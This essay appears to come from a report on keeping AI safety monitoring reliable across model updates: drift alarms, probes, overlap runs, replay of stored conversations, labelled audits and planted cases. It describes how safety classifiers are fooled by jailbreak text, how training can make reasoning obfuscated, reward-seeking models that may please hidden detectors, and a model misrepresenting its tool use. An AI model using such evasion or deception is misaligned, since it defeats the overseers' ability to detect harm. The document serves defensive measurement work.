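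This result seriously challenges the view that developers should never train a model's reasoning directly. But informative reasoning isn't necessarily candid. A list of planned edits to a program can predict those edits perfectly without mentioning that they evade the purpose of the task. A developer who trains for mutual information also can't cite high mutual information as evidence of safety, so the improvement in separate monitors is the result that matters.

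### Keeping a signal apart

The argument for reserving some signals is that a developer needs at least one that training has not influenced. For written reasoning, this means scoring only the result. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says his team's reinforcement learning rewarded only outcomes, to put as little pressure as possible on the reasoning. But he acknowledges that an earlier stage, which trained the model on example responses, did put some pressure on it.

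Training can also put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments that penalised a model for certain statements in its output, using a judge that had access only to the output, to test whether those statements would also become less common in the reasoning. If the same network writes both, hiding the reasoning from the judge may not prevent training from changing it.

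A harder problem arises when staff choose which model to release by comparing flag rates. Suppose they compare ten candidates that all have a true flag rate of 0.21%, using samples small enough that chance typically shifts a reading by 0.02 percentage points. The lowest of the ten readings will average about 0.18%, so the chosen model's flag rate will look roughly 15% lower than it is. Measuring it again on new traffic removes that error. But if the detector misses more harmful replies from some candidates than from others, choosing the lowest rate favours the model whose harmful replies it misses most often, and measuring again with the same detector won't correct this.

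Choosing among ten models by their score on a metric optimizes for that metric far less than a long training run would, but the effect accumulates over repeated choices. OpenAI says it often tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them into one update. If staff keep the adjustments that improve a particular metric, that metric has influenced the model many times before the final decision, even if it was never part of a reward.

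Keeping a signal separate from model development therefore requires rules for people as well as software. The people who develop and compare candidate models have to work without the reserved signal, and someone else has to apply it to the finished model. Even a pass-or-fail result gives developers information they can use to choose a model that passes. If a check wrongly passes one in ten unsafe candidates, and its errors are independent, a team that submits ten unsafe candidates has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. The company would need to count attempts, find the cause of each failure instead of adjusting the model until it passes, and replace the check after enough attempts.

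All this assumes that a model learns to satisfy only the particular graders used in its training. A reward seeker, a model that has come to care about pleasing whatever grades it, might also satisfy a reserved detector if it could guess what the detector looks for. To test for this tendency, Apollo Research and OpenAI took models at different stages of reinforcement learning, taught them that their grader and another authority wanted different things, and tracked which one the models tried to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which might eventually let developers catch such a tendency while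 it is forming.

Keeping a signal separate from training also has a drawback, because the signal protects people only if someone acts on it. Using it only to block releases is a reasonable compromise, since a rare veto shapes models much less than a score that staff try to improve every week. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers came close to providing such a signal, since they judged the model by using it and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that training had rewarded their approval. OpenAI overruled them because users' ratings looked good, so its promise to let such doubts block a launch will matter most when testers have doubts about a model that users like.

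## Detecting a break and keeping readings comparable

An update can break a signal even if developers keep that signal out of training. Such breaks are hard to notice because nobody labels most conversations as harmful or harmless. Operators can look for them first in the detector's scores, which they already have.

### Alarms that need no labels

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores. For every possible score x, the operator calculates the share of reference scores at or below x, does the same for recent scores, and takes the difference. The test statistic D is the largest difference:

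D = maximum over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 65% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. With 100 scores in each set, chance alone would push D above about 0.19 in one comparison in twenty. An operator who repeats the test after every message needs a threshold higher than 0.19, because each repetition could produce a false alarm.

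Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm for such changes on four safety classifiers. In each run, a classifier scored 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). The alarm compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. Leong counted a run as successful only if the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without one. Of the 800 runs, 86.8% succeeded. With windows of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

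The alarm eventually went off in all 800 runs. The failures were all false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. When Leong tested one classifier on harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Resetting the threshold on this mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. A product update that brings in more creative writing could therefore set off an alarm calibrated on simpler traffic.

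The test detects a change in scores, which can happen without any loss of accuracy. Leong's reference prompts were harmless and most of the later ones were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm. If scores rise after an update, an operator can't tell from D whether users are sending more harmful requests or the detector is giving harmless requests higher scores.

A detector can also miss harm without any visible change in its scores. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with added text that made one classifier score them as safe. The alarm on that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because they scored like ordinary traffic. Comparing two classifiers on the same prompt worked better. The first classifier scored 49 prompts as safe after an attack. Of these, 37 produced an unusually large disagreement with Llama Guard, a Meta classifier, and 46 did with the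 best alternative. The comparison helps only if the second classifier doesn't make the same mistake.

A rise in a rare harm is also hard to detect by comparing two score distributions. If a fraction of traffic changes, the true gap between the distributions can't exceed that fraction. Leong's alarm was reliable only when about 20% of traffic changed. If prevalence doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, the gap would be at most 0.002, and an operator would need nearly a million scores in each set to notice it. An alarm soon after an update is therefore more likely to reflect a change in how ordinary conversations score than a rise in a rare harm.

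A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time and can detect weaker changes. In Leong's simulation, it detected a change in 4% of traffic after about 930 prompts. But two runs of the same experiment on mixed harmless traffic gave false alarm rates of 6.6% and nearly 100%, and Leong could not reconcile the two rates.

### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to monitor accuracy more directly. They use labelled examples to train small probes on a safety classifier's activations, which estimate the chance that each verdict breaks the company's written policy. Each type of verdict has its own probe, because a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing harm and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless. A cumulative sum test sets off an alarm when doubtful verdicts become persistently more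 common than in normal traffic. People or a trusted model then label a sample, which the operator uses to refit the probes.

They tested the alarm on recorded conversations judged by Llama Guard. In each of 100 runs, they added one category of harm that the probes had not been trained on and raised its share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in every run, at a median share of 11.5%, roughly 7,300 items after the increase began. It also gave false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with normal traffic. A KS alarm on the classifier's ordinary scores also detected all 100 increases, at a median share of 13.4%, and had no false alarms. As an alarm, the new method is therefore only slightly faster than the KS alarm, and less specific.

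Its main advantage is that the operator can repair the probes without retraining the classifier. In 79 of 100 simulated episodes, the refitted system kept both its sensitivity and its rate of wrongly blocking harmless items within five percentage points of the standard set before the change. Episodes used a median of 600 labels and at most 1,500. But refitting improved measured sensitivity in only 44 of the 79 successes, so many passed partly because the damage was small.

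Repeated repairs can also make the alarm miss new harms. After each success, Sandoval and Topcu added the new category to the reference traffic and recalibrated the alarm. In two of the five sequences, the last category set off no alarm, because the harms already in the reference traffic had raised the level of doubtful verdicts that counted as normal. An operator who recalibrates after every update could likewise come to treat existing harm as normal.

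Leong changed the prompts, and Sandoval and Topcu changed the mix of conversations, but neither study updated the chatbot that a detector was monitoring. The probes also depend on the safety classifier's activations, so replacing that classifier would require new probes.

### Running old and new versions together

In an overlap run, a company keeps the old model and the old detector in service alongside their replacements. It assigns users to the models at random, and both detectors score every conversation. Suppose the flag rates are:

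| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.21% | 0.30% |
| New model | 0.11% | 0.29% |

If the company replaced both on the same day, its published series would rise 38%, from 0.21% to 0.29%. The old detector alone shows a fall of 48%, and the new one alone shows a fall of 3%.

The 48% fall is the right comparison if the old detector has the same error rates on both models, and the 3% fall is right if the new detector has the same error rates on both. The 38% rise could be right if each detector works properly only on the model it was built for and the two detectors have equal error rates on those models. This is plausible for activation probes, which may need realigning before they can be used on another model.

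Even when a detector's error rates are constant, flags and harm can fall by different percentages. With the old detector's sensitivity of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.05%, its two readings imply that prevalence fell from 0.2% to 0.075%, or by 62%. This is larger than the percentage fall in flags because the false alarms stayed the same.

At least one detector's error rates probably differ between the two models. Both detectors could have constant error rates only if the new one is very poor. If it caught about 8% of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 0.28% of harmless ones, it would give readings of 0.30% and 0.29% while prevalence fell by 62%.

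Reviewers can investigate this by reading conversations that only the new detector flagged. There are at least 180 per 100,000 conversations with the new model, compared with at least 90 with the old model. If most of the 180 are harmful, the old detector is missing a lot of harm from the new model, and the 48% fall it recorded is misleading. If most are harmless, the new detector is producing false alarms. Reading these conversations takes little effort, but it can't reveal harm that both detectors miss.

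### The US unemployment survey of 1994

Official statisticians have used overlap runs for decades, but a US example shows how they can mislead. In January 1994 the government changed the questions in the Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, and replaced paper forms with computers. It had been testing the new method since July 1992 on a separate sample of 12,000 households, while still interviewing 60,000 with the old method. Measured unemployment was higher in the smaller sample, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the change to raise the official rate by about 0.45 percentage points.

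When the main survey adopted the new method, the statisticians switched the smaller sample to the old method until May 1994. If the new method had caused the higher readings, the smaller sample should have shown lower unemployment than the main survey. Instead, its rate stayed higher. *The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1998) estimated that the new method added only 0.08 points, which was not statistically significant, while something about the smaller sample added 0.41. Supervisors suggested that the smaller sample's interviewers had fewer households each and more time to follow up people who had not responded.

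Polivka and Miller still needed an assumption to separate the two effects, so they assumed that each method worked the same way before and after January 1994. If they had instead assumed that the two samples were equivalent, their estimates would have implied that the new method raised unemployment by about 0.49 points before the switch and lowered it by about 0.33 afterwards, which is hard to believe. Payroll records and unemployment-insurance claims also pointed to an effect of about 0.08.

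The new method changed the total only slightly, but it changed some figures within the total more. It raised measured unemployment among people aged 65 or over by about half. It also added almost eight percentage points to the share of unemployed people classified as returning to the labour market, which had been 24.6% in 1993. An AI company should likewise compare individual categories of harm, because increases in some categories can offset decreases in others and leave the total stable.

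When companies give a new model to staff or volunteers first, the readings may not be comparable with those from other users, because these people use the product differently and engineers watch them more closely. Randomly assigning users to the old or new version prevents the difference in use but not the difference in monitoring. Swapping the versions between groups partway through would help reveal both, although users may carry habits from one version to the other.

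### Replaying stored conversations

A company can also compare models on the same requests before releasing the new one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models.

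The researchers compared the method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts selected because they had caused problems before. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive releases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the usual tests predicted 7. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but it had no overall advantage over that forecast.

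Some estimates were badly wrong. Replay predicted "calculator hacking" in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the live product. To find these differences, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and compared the resulting rate with the real one. Any company using replay should run this check, because a method that can't reproduce the old model's known rate is unlikely to measure the new model's correctly.

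A more basic limit is that users' next messages depend on the model's replies. Suppose someone asks for a dangerous recipe and the new model asks what it's for. A real user might give up, or invent an innocent reason and get the recipe, but a replay that generates only one reply stops before either can happen. The stored conversation also contains the old model's replies. If the new model would have refused at the start, the user might never have sent the message the company is now replaying.

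Using another model's conversations mattered less than one might expect in OpenAI's tests. Without the software differences, the largest resulting error would have been a factor of about 2.5, and early attempts to simulate more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. But replay may be weaker for harms that develop over long conversations. It predicted signs of emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the real rate was 32.1. Software differences could also have contributed to that error.

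For agents, the company also has to imitate the files and services that the agent uses, since an untested model shouldn't act on live systems. OpenAI had a language model simulate tool responses in its employees' coding sessions. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, another model mistook the simulation for the real session 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

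Replay also avoids the common problem of models recognising artificial tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, the model labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

Outside auditors can use a less accurate version of the method without access to users' private conversations. Its average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Auditors could therefore detect large differences between models but would miss many smaller ones.

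The study also suggests that companies should look for breaks during a model's deployment as well as at releases. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. However, the largest changes between models were greater than the largest changes during a deployment.

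### Labelled audits

A labelled audit estimates prevalence without relying on the detector's output, so the company can use the results to correct its daily flag rate, as researchers used official flu data to correct Google's estimates. Because the sample includes unflagged conversations, the company can also use it to estimate the detector's sensitivity.

The difficulty is the number of labels. For a margin of error e, expressed as a fraction of the prevalence, the sample size at 95% confidence is about:

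n = 1.96² × (1 − π) ÷ (π × e²)

Estimating a prevalence of 0.01% to within 10% requires labelling about 3.8 million randomly sampled conversations. Only about 384 of them would be harmful, and the precision depends mainly on that number. At one conversation a minute, the labelling would take one person about 32 years of full-time work. Williams and colleagues found similarly low rates in GPT-5.4 replies, with disallowed content about violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 and about self-harm in 3.7.

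Social media companies face the same problem when they want to report how much harmful content their systems catch. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) warns that simple random sampling could be a disproportionate burden and proposes stratified sampling, which divides content into groups and samples some more heavily than others.

A company can form these groups by detector score. If it labels one in ten high-scoring conversations and one in a thousand of the rest, each harmful conversation found in the first group counts as 10 and each one in the second as 1,000. Suppose the company puts the top-scoring 0.5% of conversations in one group and the rest in the other, then divides its labels between them as efficiently as possible. The table shows how many labels it needs to estimate a prevalence of 0.01% to within 10%.

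| Share of all harm in the top-scoring 0.5% | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random sampling, without scores | 3.8 million |
| 80% | 1.0 million |
| 95% | 330,000 |
| 99% | 110,000 |

In the 80% case, about 870,000 of the million labels go to low-scoring conversations, which are rarely harmful but account for a fifth of all harm. An operator who assumed that this group contained no harm would need only about 15,000 labels. But the estimate would then be 0.008% instead of 0.01%, and it would fall further if an update made the detector miss more harm.

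The method works even with an inaccurate detector, as long as every conversation has a known chance of selection above zero, the company uses those chances to weight the results, and the labels are correct. Pinterest has run a daily audit like this for over a year to measure the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that a change in the scores should widen the margin of error rather than bias the estimate. When Pinterest updates the model that produces the scores, it draws samples using both the old and new versions and checks that the estimates agree.

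The invented example supports this. If the company planned for 95% of harm to score highly and an update reduced this to 80%, the same 330,000 labels would give a margin of about 18% instead of 10%. But before the update, the company would expect to find only about one harmful conversation among the roughly 250,000 low-scoring ones it labelled. It would have nearly a 30% chance of finding none and would then report too narrow a margin. A company should therefore report how many harmful cases it found in each group as well as the overall estimate.

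Language models make large audits affordable. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day, so it could produce 3.8 million labels in less than four days, at about 5% of the cost of human review. However, these labels have errors too, and with a harm this rare, most of the positive labels could be false. People could check every positive label, but that would not reveal the harmful conversations the model missed. Dobi and colleagues send a random subsample to human reviewers and regularly retest the model on examples labelled by experts.

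Changes to human review can also make audit readings less comparable. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the reported prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and new workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. It also said that AI tools would help measure prevalence in later reports. The next edition, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), describes prevalence as consistent, but that alone doesn't show that the method stayed the same. Relabelling an old sample under the new procedure would directly measure the effect of the change.

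Labs also use other signals to choose which conversations to examine. OpenAI had models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. This could help reveal unfamiliar problems, since OpenAI doesn't have to name the problem in advance. But a twofold difference is too small to greatly reduce the number of conversations that need labelling to estimate how common a rare harm is.

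### Planting known cases

An operator can measure sensitivity with little effort by inserting conversations it knows are harmful and counting how many reach the dashboard. Suppose 400 planted cases produced 320 recorded flags before an update, and the flag rate on real traffic then halves from 0.21% to 0.105%. If harm has fallen, the planted cases should still produce about 320 flags. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.275, they should produce about 110, and if half the records are missing, they should produce about 160. Comparing the detector's own log with the dashboard would show whether records are being lost.

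With 400 planted harmful cases, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 80% is about four percentage points. Because every planted case is harmful, this method takes far less work than labelling millions of conversations. The experiment in which Anthropic's vendor showed testers a dangerous command used the same method, with people as the detectors.

Leong found a fault that planted cases would expose quickly. An operator who uses a reasoning model as a detector may limit the length of its output to save money. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to return a valid score for any of 100 prompts, because they used up the limit before answering. If the software records an empty answer as a default "safe" score, the dashboard will show no harm.

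A higher token limit could cause a less obvious error. With 46 tokens, o3 returned a valid score for harmless prompts half the time, but it needed 117 to do so for harmful prompts with an attack added. A limit between these could therefore lose more harmful cases than harmless ones. Leong did not separate the effect of harmfulness from those of length and the added text, but counting empty answers as failures would be sensible in any case.

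Planted cases measure sensitivity only to the kinds of harm somebody has thought to plant. They can also become outdated when the model changes, because the new model's harmful replies may look different. To replace them, the company has to make the new model produce harmful text in a closed environment. If the model detects the test and refuses, the company may get too few examples or unnatural ones.

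Planted cases also carry safety and privacy risks. A planted threat could lead reviewers to contact the police unless the company can identify and remove it in time. But reviewers who know which cases are planted may treat them differently. Copying real users' conversations makes the cases more realistic but compromises those users' privacy. Most companies cannot legally create or keep some material, such as child sexual abuse images, even for testing.

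### Keeping some users on the old version

A company can keep a random group of users on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one, and compare the two groups live. Unlike replay, this comparison includes how people respond to each model's answers and the misuse they learn over several weeks. The company still needs a detector or labelling procedure that works equally well on both versions.

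As in an A/B test, measuring changes in rare harms requires a large held-back group. If a harm affects one conversation in 10,000, detecting a one-fifth difference would take about two million conversations from the held-back users, even with far more data from everyone else.

The main drawback is that the users held back don't get the safer product. If a company with a billion weekly users kept 1% of them on an old model, that would be 10 million people. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, about 15,000 of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week. Withholding an update that improves replies to those users would be very hard to justify. The company could move sensitive conversations to the new model, but then it could no longer compare the two models on the harm it most needed to measure.

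An old version can also have known security weaknesses, and attackers might open many accounts until they are assigned to it. Following the same people for weeks requires the company to keep linked records of their use, which is more intrusive than sampling separate conversations. Replay also raises privacy concerns because it requires stored conversations. OpenAI's replay study used only de-identified chats from people who allowed their data to be used to improve models, so its results may not describe users who opted out.

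A short holdback is easiest to defend when the update isn't expected to improve safety and there is a rule for ending the holdback early if the old version proves more harmful. Keeping the old detector running silently on everyone's conversations is much less risky, because no user has to receive an inferior model. This takes extra computing, and it reveals changes in the detector but can't replace a comparison between models.

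### What each method can measure

The methods provide information about different terms in the flag-rate formula: prevalence (π), sensitivity (s), the false positive rate (f) and the recording rate (r).

| Method | Term it pins down | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS alarm on scores | None; it detects a change in scores | Investigating false alarms | Rare harms, and harm that scores as safe |
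| Probes that estimate wrong verdicts | s and f, while the probes stay calibrated | Typically several hundred labels per repair | Harm already treated as normal |
| Overlap run | Differences in s and f between detectors, once reviewers read the disagreements | Running two models and two detectors | Harm that both detectors miss |
| Replay | Change in π on past requests, if s and f are constant | Computing and stored conversations | Users' later messages and new uses |
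| Labelled audit | π, and also s and f when compared with the flags | Up to millions of labels for rare harms | Harm that the policy or the labellers miss |
| Planted cases | s and r | Creating and handling harmful material | Kinds of harm that nobody planted |
| Users held back | Change in π in live use, if s and f are constant | Exposing some users to an inferior version | Rare harms in a small group |
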